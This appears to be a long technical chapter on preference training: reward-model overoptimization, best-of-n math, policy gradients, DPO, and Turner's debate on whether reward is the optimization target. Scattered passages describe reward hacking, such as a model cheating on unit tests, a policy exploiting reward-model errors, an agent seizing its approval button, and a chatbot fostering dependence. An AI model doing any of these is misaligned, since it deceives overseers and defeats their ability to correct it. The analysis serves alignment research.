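*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls this problem the reward-model generalization gap. The gap is the difference between a reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences among responses like the labelled ones and its accuracy among responses that the trained policy writes. Developers usually test reward models on comparisons held out from the labelled data, so they measure only the first kind of accuracy.

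Arthur could recover from a bad extrapolation because Hugh can keep rating its actions. In preference training, developers usually keep the reward model fixed for a whole run, so no one rates new kinds of response. Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 100,000 responses, and the reward model scored them without human review. By the end of their counselling run, about 60% of replies to test prompts began with "Okay". A psychologist reviewing 1% of training responses would have seen about five per step, and by then roughly three of the five would have begun that way.

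*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy began to apologize persistently, and the run collapsed.

### The best of a hundred responses

Training favours responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The reward model's mistakes therefore matter more than they would if they affected good and bad responses at random.

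The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a response's true quality and the reward model's error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.

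Quality and error vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winning response therefore has a true quality of about 1.8. Someone who could see true quality would have picked a response with a quality of about 2.5.

| Responses to choose from | Top score | Its true quality | Quality if chosen by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
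| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

In general, for normal variables centred on zero, a response with score s has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where q is quality and e is error. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the best-scored of 100 responses would score about 5.6 but be worth only about 1.1. Even so, choosing from more responses would still improve quality.

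That changes when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a response has a score of 6. With normal errors, a quality of 3 and an error of 3 is about 8,000 times more likely than a quality of 0 and an error of 6. If the likelihood of a large error instead falls only with the cube of its size, an error of 6 is one eighth as likely as an error of 3. A quality of 0 is still about 90 times more likely than a quality of 3, so the response is about 11 times more likely to have a quality of 0 and an error of 6 than a quality of 3 and an error of 3.

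*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to that of responses picked at random as the score needed for selection rises. If the error's tail is instead sufficiently light, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

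The penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't necessarily prevent the bad case. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a score of 1,000 to one in a million of the starting model's responses. A policy that writes such a response once in 500 replies raises its average score by about 2, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.013. Its other replies are unchanged, so the typical reply gets no better.

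Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also used a search algorithm to look for text with extreme scores, but the best text it found scored only about two points above average and was so improbable that a policy would have to change a lot to write it even occasionally. However, their reassuring result for light tails assumes that error is independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice.

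### When more optimization makes responses worse

When errors are independent and normally distributed, stronger selection can waste effort but never does harm. Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that stronger selection does become harmful with learned reward models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against these smaller models, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

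As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the true gain fitted the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses, and returns to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

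Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall mainly to responses unlike the training data, since random error alone would not have caused it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons.

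These experiments measure how far a learned score departs from its labeller's preferences, but not how far a labeller's quick choice departs from the one they would make after careful thought, a second source of error that Gao and colleagues acknowledged. A policy could therefore do well on their test and still fail Christiano's condition.

More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare the problem to picking the best of many independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. In their model, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

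$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of drift allowed, measured by KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this by about 41%, provided that K doubles too. Allowing more drift than the data supports risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root, though for the smallest reward models it did no better than growth in proportion to log M.

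### Counselling replies and short stories

Baldo and colleagues measured the quality of their models' counselling replies and short stories with separate benchmarks. Training on the reward model alone raised the reward score steadily, but the benchmark results rose and then fell.

They compared this with Dynalize, a method that adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, looks for an undesirable habit that the reward model seems to score highly, and may add a description of it to a list. Another language model checks every new response against the list, and each match takes 0.5 off the reward. A reply with a reward score of 1.4 and two matches therefore ends up with 0.4, below a reply with no matches and a score of 0.9. The penalty for a habit is removed once the habit disappears.

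| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark result | Final benchmark result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Late in training, the policies trained with penalties scored lower than the others on the reward model (0.92 against 1.00 in counselling and 10.93 against 12.19 in stories) but higher on the benchmarks. The benchmarks are also estimates of quality, but the policies didn't train on them, so they are a useful check on the reward model.

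Without penalties, almost all the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In counselling, the benchmark category for natural, unformulaic language declined the most, from 3.29 when overall performance peaked to 2.52 near the end. The reward model only partly explains this kind of decline. An opening "Okay" is harmless in one reply, so even Hugh might not object to it if he rated that reply alone. He could mark it down as a habit only if he knew about the other replies.

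Training on whole conversations didn't cure over-optimization, even though the reward model's input then included the policy's earlier replies, which might have exposed such habits. In the multi-turn runs with the simulated patient, the benchmark result again rose and then fell while the reward score kept climbing. Some of the same habits returned, including packing several questions into one reply.

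They also tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000 or so, each pairing a response that showed a known bad habit with one that didn't. The new reward model predicted held-out preferences about as well as the old one, with 78.61% accuracy compared with 78.48%. But training against it produced the same rise and fall, mostly through new bad habits.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) suggests that if developers stop the reward model from favouring length, training may exploit confidence or flattery instead, because features such as length and a confident tone tend to occur together and partly indicate quality. Tests on a fixed set of responses can miss this change because it appears only in what the newly trained policy writes. The paper recommends training at least two starting policies against the corrected reward model and watching for unintended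 changes.

A small share of bad preferences can make a policy worse at its tasks. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) mixed preferences for following instructions with preferences for hedging words. When 20% of the preferences were for hedging words, policies first got better at their tasks, then hedged too much and got worse. Performance also fell when the share was 10%.

### Reported approval and real approval

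Even a perfect prediction of Hugh's ratings would include his mistakes. In *In defense of maximization*, Christiano concedes that approval is a proxy for good consequences and that the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. In an extreme case, merely viewing a proposal could compromise the overseer's computer and give the agent control of the approval signal.

He gave several reasons to think the problem is manageable. The overseer rates actions rather than consequences, so an agent has fewer ways to get a high rating for something bad. She can ask AI systems about as capable as the agent to find objections, or judge an argument between two agents with rival proposals. Weaker systems can also look for faults in the approval process before she sees a proposal, which matters most when nobody could repair the fault afterwards.

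The first defence applies to preference training as long as labellers rate responses and developers don't replace their ratings with outcome-based labels. The defences that rely on assistants apply only while people are comparing responses. A labeller could ask an assistant to check a quotation, for example, but a fixed reward model later scores unfamiliar responses without such help.

Christiano's last defence was to have approval guide the agent's internal decisions as well. Suppose Hugh overrates answers that cite many books. An agent that maximizes his reported approval has a reason to find this out and add citations. An agent that is approval-directed internally would first consider whether Hugh approves of looking for weaknesses in his judgement. Since he doesn't, the agent wouldn't look for them, though it might still misjudge what he wants. Christiano hoped that the low-level routines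 this approach can't cover would be weaker than the overseer.

Byrnes compares this to pride. A person who admires someone honest, and is proud of his own honesty, usually doesn't want to win that person's approval with a lie. The lie might work, but he imagines how his hero would react to the plan now, and he dislikes that reaction. An approval-directed agent would likewise judge a plan to manipulate its overseer by her present standards, even if she would approve after the manipulation. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build this into an AI system.

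Preference training rewards finished responses, including ones that score well for reasons the overseer would reject. It has no equivalent of internal approval, in which the overseer evaluates the steps that lead to a response. The model doesn't need to look for the reward model's weaknesses, because training tries many responses and reinforces those that score well. If responses about galaxies happened to score well, a policy could start writing about galaxies without any internal step for the overseer to reject. Internal approval would help against a model that plans to exploit its overseer, but it wouldn't stop training from accidentally reinforcing bad habits.

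### Remedies that bring the overseer back

Fresh comparisons do the most to restore Arthur's relationship with Hugh, because people judge the new kinds of response that training produces. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds a gain proportional to log k. Going from three rounds to nine would therefore add only as much as going from one to three. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank with each round but never disappeared, and that improvements began to level off after three rounds.

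The retraining experiment in counselling only partly tested this remedy. Baldo and colleagues labelled the new pairs automatically, using the old reward model and the list of penalties, and then kept the new reward model fixed during training.

New comparisons also need to cover the prompts where feedback is biased. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a theoretical working paper, considers the case where these are a small share of all prompts. If the share is 1%, only about one in a hundred randomly chosen comparisons will involve one of them. Even after developers find these prompts, a majority vote among labellers may not correct the bias, because most labellers may prefer the worse reply.

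One drawback of fresh comparisons is that they let the policy's responses influence later scores, which a fixed reward model prevents. For example, labellers who have read many flattering replies may come to expect them.

Uncertainty estimates bring the score closer to the expected rating that Arthur maximizes. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, as before. One reply scores 3 with an error variance of 1, so its expected quality is 1.5. Another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, so its expected quality is 1.6. An ordinary reward model ranks the first reply higher, but Arthur would choose the second.

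Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores disagree. Lambert and Calandra report that using a group of reward models partly reduces over-optimization. But models trained on the same labels may share a mistake, such as a preference for length, and then their disagreement will be low even where their scores are wrong. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a method called WARM that needs less computation because it averages the weights of several reward models into one robust model. The combined model gives a single score, so developers can no longer see where the originals disagreed.

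Some remedies limit the damage without making the score a better predictor of considered approval. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't give better true scores for the same amount of movement. *Discretizing Reward Models* found that coarser scores protected performance on the main task when some preferences were spurious. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a reward model that adapts to the policy's internal state during training. This addresses the problem of a fixed model, but the adaptation itself doesn't use input from the overseer.

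Penalties could bring back an overseer, though Dynalize doesn't yet use them this way. Language models decide which habits to penalize and which responses show them, and they can only react to habits that have already appeared. But the descriptions of these habits are short, and the counselling run produced only 20. Although Hugh could not read 100,000 replies during a training run, he could consider 20 proposed penalties at length and reject any he disagreed with.

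## What policy-gradient updates do instead of choosing the best-rated response

The fifth condition for approval-direction is that the agent takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur meets it by comparing the options each time it acts. A chatbot instead computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the reply is complete. Past scores shaped the probabilities, but in ordinary use the reward model plays no part, and the code doesn't compare possible replies or predict a rating before the user sees the reply.

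Even a reward model that predicted Hugh's ratings perfectly would not determine how training turns scores into behaviour. Reinforcement learning on language models usually does this with a policy gradient, a method that raises the probability of sampled responses scoring above a baseline and lowers the probability of the others.

### From scores to weights

Let θ stand for the weights of the language model, the numbers that training adjusts. For a single prompt x, and leaving out the drift penalty, the policy's average score is

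$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Training moves the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. The reward model's scores don't depend on θ, so only the probabilities contribute:

$$\nabla J=\sum_{y} r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The second form follows because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. This form is an average over responses generated by the policy. Developers can't score every possible response to a prompt, but they can estimate this average from a sample.

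They can also subtract a baseline b from every score. The probabilities always add up to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses, and the subtraction leaves ∇J unchanged while making the estimate less noisy. After the model writes a response y, the update is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where η is the step size. A score above the baseline makes the response more likely, and a score below it makes the response less likely. The update uses the score of a response that the model happened to write. It involves no search for a better one.

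### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the policy turns three adjustable numbers, called logits, into their probabilities. It does this by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The expected change to the logit of response i is then proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average score. With the probabilities and scores below, r̄ is 0.514.

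| Response | Probability | Score | Score minus average | Expected change to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | −0.014 | −0.0126 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.6 | +0.086 | +0.0077 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.486 | +0.0049 |

C's score exceeds the average by almost six times as much as B's does, but B is sampled nine times as often as C, so the update reinforces B more. An approval-directed agent with the same scores would choose C immediately.

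If training repeats the exact expected update with a step size of 1, B's probability climbs to about two thirds while C's is still near a tenth. C overtakes B only after about 110 updates, and its probability then approaches 1. So for a long stretch of training, the most likely response is B, which was not the most likely at the start and is not the best.

Real updates come from sampled responses, so progress is less smooth. Nine times in ten the model writes A and hardly changes. When it writes C, a single update raises C's logit by about 0.48, roughly a hundred times the expected change. Two runs that differ only in their random draws can therefore first sample C at very different times.

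The drift penalty changes where training ends. With the penalty included, the policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the table shows the starting policy and β is 0.1, the ideal policy writes C 56% of the time, A 34% and B 9%. Even perfect training would leave the worst response in about a third of the replies. With β at 0.02, C would be almost certain. How closely the ideal policy approaches Arthur's rule thus depends on how large the differences in score are compared with β.

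### How PPO and GRPO vary the update

PPO and GRPO keep this basic update but change how they compute the baseline and how far one batch can move the policy. PPO trains a second network to predict the final score from a partly written response, which gives each token its own baseline. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that researchers still dispute how good these baselines are for language models. PPO also removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set percentage, often 20%, from what it was when the model wrote the response.

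GRPO needs no second network because it samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Every token in a response gets the same credit. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter texts. In the three-response example, the responses in a group of eight would all be A 43% of the time. Every score would then equal the average, and the policy would learn nothing from that group.

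In its usual form, GRPO also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven responses are A and one is B, B gets exactly the same credit as C would in its place, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the scores. The credit therefore doesn't reflect how much better C is than B. Arthur's decision at the bridge depended on the size of the ratings, since a 1% risk of collapse outweighed the small inconvenience of a detour. GRPO can still favour C over B when both appear in one group, but that seldom happens with these probabilities.

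### Unsampled responses and unrated prompts

Arthur estimates a rating for every available action, whereas a policy-gradient update responds directly only to what the policy has written. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning produced about eight responses per prompt, so a response with a 1% probability had only about an 8% chance of appearing. An excellent answer that the starting model would write once in a million attempts will almost certainly never get a score.

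The update still changes the probabilities of unsampled responses, regardless of their quality. When the model writes A and A scores below average, the update slightly raises the logits of B and C. B's logit rises nine times as much as C's because B was nine times as likely before the update.

Christiano's own scheme for reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because the operator scores only actions that the learner proposes. The gap between Arthur's rule and a policy gradient therefore also exists outside chatbots.

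A language model also has no separate set of logits for each prompt. One set of weights handles all of them, so an update for a response y to prompt x changes the probability of a response y′ to another prompt x′. For a small step, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx \eta\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The dot product measures how much the two responses depend on the same weights in the same way. Suppose a numbered list earns a high score on a question about baking bread. If the dot product is positive, the model also becomes more likely to use a numbered list when someone writes about a death in the family. Arthur would predict what Hugh thinks of a list in reply to that message, but the update uses only the score for the reply about bread.

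This spillover is also why training on thirty thousand prompts can affect how the policy responds to the millions of different messages that users send. But the policy's behaviour on a new prompt depends on how closely that prompt resembles scored prompts inside the network, and the behaviour may or may not match the overseer's judgment.

### Habits without a prediction of approval

The three-response policy consists of only three logits, yet it can end up producing C nearly every time. None of the logits represents Hugh, his rating or the reward model's score. A large language model could represent these, but the update doesn't require it to.

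An approval-directed agent needs a way to estimate the overseer's approval when it chooses an action. In the version Byrnes describes, a learned imitation of the overseer rates plans as the agent considers them. In preference training, the reward model imitates the overseer, but it is separate from the policy, and developers can discard it when training ends.

Christiano's original essay, *Approval directed agents* (2014), allows a more generous reading. He accepted that an approval-directed agent would do many things out of habit. It might follow a simple heuristic because the heuristic had led to approved actions, without thinking about approval each time, and its habits together would still lead it to do what the user approves of. On this reading, a chatbot built entirely from well-chosen habits might qualify as approval-directed.

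The reading works as long as the habits suit the situation. When a habit produced something odd, Arthur could fall back on predicting Hugh's opinion, but a policy made only of habits has no such fallback. The safety argument that Arthur will do whatever Hugh most approves of in an unforeseen case depends on that fallback.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can put the comparison back by using best-of-n sampling on every message, so that the user sees whichever of n responses the reward model scores highest:

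$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\,\in\,\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y)$$

This is Arthur's rule applied to a short list. The system as a whole compares options by predicted rating at the moment of choice, so a change in the overseer's opinion can take effect immediately. If developers install a new reward model, the system starts choosing by the new scores with no change to the language model. A policy trained by gradient updates would behave as before until someone retrained it.

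The method's weakness is the list. With the starting probabilities of the three-response example, best-of-n gives the following results.

| Number of responses | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 16 | 19% | 67% | 15% |
| 100 | under 1% | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

With 16 responses, the system usually chooses B because C usually isn't among them. Reaching C reliably takes hundreds of attempts at every message, and even those would almost never produce a response that the model writes once in a million attempts. Best-of-n always chooses the response that the reward model rates highest, but only from those the language model generates.

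Because best-of-n takes extra compute for every reply, developers might train the language model to imitate the winning replies. The trained model needs less compute per reply, but it relies on learned tendencies instead of comparing candidates, and its probabilities again depend on past scores. Of the procedures in common use, best-of-n without this extra training comes closest to meeting the fifth condition.

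### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization moves in the other direction, since it has no separate reward model even during training. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under the drift penalty. Solving that formula for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the reward model's scores would go. Let y_w be the response a labeller preferred and y_l the one the labeller rejected. Training minimizes

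$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin m measures how much more the policy has shifted towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. Each update increases the margin, and the change is larger when the policy has shifted more towards the rejected response.

In the three-response example, the differences between scores can be recovered from the changes in probability. Under the ideal policy for β = 0.1, C's probability rises from 1% to 56% and A's falls from 90% to 34%. Taking the logarithm of each response's ratio of new to old probability and multiplying by 0.1 gives about +0.40 for C and −0.10 for A. The difference is 0.5, which equals the gap between their scores of 1.0 and 0.5.

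The policy writes its replies the same way as before, even if someone outside can recover the scores from it. Recovering them also requires the starting model's probabilities, which a deployed chatbot doesn't calculate, and the equality holds only for a perfectly trained policy. The equality therefore doesn't show that the policy contains a prediction of approval that it consults.

Direct preference optimization changes which responses can gain probability. Its pairs usually come from a log, so training can favour a response that the policy didn't generate. If C beat A in the log, the update pushes the policy towards C even though the policy would rarely have generated it. Responses missing from the log still change only through side effects. For example, the margin between the preferred and rejected responses can grow while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster.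 The lost probability then goes to responses that no labeller compared.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers rarely trained policies directly on human feedback until interest revived with language models. They note that a separate reward model has advantages, including that developers can test it on its own. This matters for the comparison with Arthur, because a developer using direct preference optimization has no separate prediction of the overseer's opinion to check against the overseer's actual opinion.

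### Turner on what reward does

Researchers have long argued about this difference between the score used in training and the habits training produces in reinforcement learning in general. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, opened the argument with *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. He argued that we should not, by default, expect training with reward to produce such an agent.

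His main example is a robot that puts away rubbish. Whenever it succeeds, a person presses a button that triggers an update. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the updates strengthen whatever connects seeing rubbish with picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it press buttons more in future. Past training gave it no reason to want that, and a robot that cares about tidiness has a reason to avoid it.

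Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid implying that the agent must enjoy or seek reward. He also thought that most practitioners treat a reward as a statement of how good an outcome is, when they should treat it as a schedule for strengthening some behaviours and weakening others. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues similarly suggest treating learned reward functions as aids to training a policy, not as specifications to optimize.

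Two standard arguments support the opposite conclusion, and Turner answered both. One relies on theorems showing that some algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. This happens in the three-response example, where exact updates eventually reach C. But such theorems generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action. An algorithm that did this would eventually force a person to cross the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough, whereas real people can decline to try it even once.

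The other argument is that training selects agents for high reward and so must produce agents that aim at it. Turner replied that evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making them aim at it. If reward always comes with reaching a red object, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching red objects, so reward alone can't determine which aim the agent acquires.

He later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, naming PPO and REINFORCE (the plain update derived above). "Model-free" means that the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of its environment. This excludes many of the systems people had raised against him, but the argument still covers preference training with PPO.

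### Replies to Turner

In his reply to Turner's essay, Christiano agreed that trained policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything. But he expected an agent that understands the world well to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because in practice the rewarded actions are not always the ones that complete the task. Since gradient descent generally finds policies that earn more reward, he saw this as a strong reason to expect the reward-seeking policy. He also thought humans were weak evidence on the question, since much besides reinforcement learning shapes what people want.

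Turner answered that a policy gradient works only on what the agent does. He described an agent that likes raspberries and knows that a maze contains a blueberry with a larger reward. If the agent expects that getting the blueberry would change its tastes, it can stay out of the maze, and training then never pushes it towards blueberries. Another participant found this combination of abilities odd, because an agent that could foresee how an update would change it could also foresee the larger reward and would go and get it.

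In single-turn preference training, the model has little chance to avoid particular training situations, because the developers choose the prompts and it can't skip one. It could still avoid a kind of response by never writing it, but doing this on purpose would require a model that tries to steer its own training. A model can also fail to sample good responses without any such motive.

Human feedback also meets Christiano's condition that earning reward differs from doing the task. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a model trained on it can almost always do slightly better by predicting what will make a person give the highest rating. Reward models differ from careful judgement on many prompts, which gives the model more ways to earn reward without doing the task better. Chatbot training also covers an unusually broad range of prompts, and Turner himself noted that broad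 training might favour thoughts about reward, because they could help with both mazes and sonnets, while a skill specific to mazes helps only with mazes.

However, a policy can get much of the same gain from habits. One that always adds a polite opening and a safety warning will score well with a reward model that overrates both, without predicting its ratings. Whether training produces habits like these or a general ability to predict approval depends on how much that ability would add to the score beyond what the habits earn, and on how easily gradient descent finds it from the starting model.

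The starting model matters more than Turner first assumed. He acknowledged in his essay that he had not analysed the effect of pretraining a language model on text before reinforcement learning. In late 2025 he accepted that such a model already has a concept of reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He considered reward optimizers more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce one spontaneously. He argued that familiar examples of reward hacking, such as code written to pass particular tests, show that models find unintended ways to score well but do not establish whether the models are pursuing the score itself.

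Other people read the same examples differently. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, withdrew his praise and later restored it, adding that he thought reward-seeking behaviour was very likely and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on unit tests was an instance of it. He still agreed with Turner that reward-seeking isn't true by definition. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) describes the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is. The strongest cases for Gwern's view are systems that plan by searching for high reward, which a chatbot sampling its next token doesn't do unless it has learned to.

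Turner's argument applies to more kinds of agents than Arthur, and a reward optimizer wouldn't be Arthur either. A reward optimizer would seize the button that records its ratings if it could, while Arthur would first predict how Hugh would rate that action. Showing that a chatbot seeks high scores therefore wouldn't show that it is approval-directed.

### Christiano on black-box search

In 2014 Christiano doubted that training of this general kind could produce Arthur. *Approval directed agents* raises three difficulties with a search that treats possible agents as black boxes, tests their behaviour and keeps the best. Data on approval would be scarce. The search would give no control over an agent's internal workings, which Christiano expected to be optimized for whatever measure of approval-directedness guided the search. And an agent that maximized reported approval in tests might not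 do so elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximize reproduction.

The last two difficulties lead to different kinds of agent. If the internal workings pursue the measure, the agent wants to look approval-directed, but if success in tests doesn't carry over, it may pursue something else. Christiano's reply to Turner eight years later is closer to the first worry, and Turner states the second in almost the same words when he argues from evolution.

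Christiano accepted in the essay that scarce data and poor generalization would also be problems for anyone trying to give a machine a particular goal. He thought it unlikely that people would build advanced AI by black-box search. In a note added by 2016, he withdrew the section's conclusions. He now thought that powerful black-box search, or stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent using small samples of data), could probably produce approval-directed agents. His priority was to make this work or to understand exactly what prevented it.

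The note doesn't explain how he would answer his earlier objections. It says only that a suitable training method probably exists, which is a weaker claim than that any method rewarding approved actions will work. Preference training has reduced the first difficulty, because companies now collect many comparisons and reward models generalize from them to new responses. It offers no particular solution to the other two. A policy gradient adjusts every weight in the network, but the adjustments depend on the scores of finished responses, so it can't distinguish a model that predicts Hugh's opinion from one whose habits earn the same scores.

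### What "approval maximizer" describes

The term "approval maximizer" best fits the optimum of training. Without a drift penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to every prompt, which is what Arthur would choose if the scores were Hugh's expected ratings. With the penalty, the ideal policy only shifts probability towards higher-scoring responses, and the worst response can keep a third of the probability, as in the example. The term is then fair for the limit as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks to zero.

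Approval maximization describes the training process in a weaker sense. Each update follows an estimate of the direction in which the average score rises fastest, so training is meant to increase approval as the reward model measures it. A mountaineer who always walks uphill in fog is also trying to gain height, but may spend a long time on a lower ridge. Similarly, the policy in the example favours B for dozens of updates.

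Turner reports an exchange with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that partly concerned this distinction. Bengio had described reinforcement learning as training agents to maximize reward. A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a policy with the highest reward, while Turner was denying that the resulting policy itself aims at reward. Turner thought Bengio had meant more than that, but the two claims, as the reader put them, are compatible.

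That the trained model is an "approval maximizer" is a hypothesis about how it chooses replies, and neither the objective nor the update establishes it. The hypothesis would be true if the model predicted how the overseer would rate its possible replies and wrote the one with the highest predicted rating. One sign would be that, after receiving information that the overseer's standards had changed, the model adjusted its replies correctly without further training, on kinds of request where it had no habit to follow. Following an explicit instruction about style would be poor evidence, because chatbots learn to follow instructions from anyone. High scores on familiar prompts would also be poor evidence, because habits can produce them just as well.

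## Whether training on single responses produces a short-sighted model

Single-turn preference training has a myopic objective, which counts only the reward for the current action. This doesn't guarantee a myopic model, because the trained model could still choose actions for their effect on later turns or episodes.

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed in 2020 about whether the benefits of one-step training outweigh its drawbacks, but both thought it was unlikely to limit a capable agent to short-term thinking. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method, MONA. MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks, but they warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never directly encouraged.

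### Aims that leave the score unchanged

One-step training affects a long-term aim only when the aim changes the score of the current reply. Suppose two chatbots help a student with algebra. One aims only to answer her question, while the other aims to make her rely on it for the rest of the year. Both write the same clear explanation, since that also serves the long-term aim. They get the same score, and the episode ends before any difference between them appears. If the second chatbot left out a step so that she had to come back, a labeller might notice the gap, and the lower score would discourage the omission.

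The drift penalty makes this precise. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the odds between two replies to the same prompt are

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

If the scores are equal, the odds stay as they were in the starting model. Suppose the starting model ends half its replies with an invitation to return tomorrow. If the invitation doesn't change the reward model's score, the ideal policy still includes it half the time. If it lowers the score by 0.05 points and β is 0.02, the odds of including it fall to about 1 to 12. A habit that serves a later aim can therefore persist unchanged if it doesn't affect the score, and almost disappear if it lowers the score slightly.

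Long-term aims could come from pretraining. *Non-myopia stories*, an online essay that collects arguments from several researchers, points out that a language model can imitate people with long-term plans and might adopt their aims along with their style. It also suggests that long-term goals may be easier to learn because they need no end date. Its example is an AI that earns a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight", and both earn the same reward.

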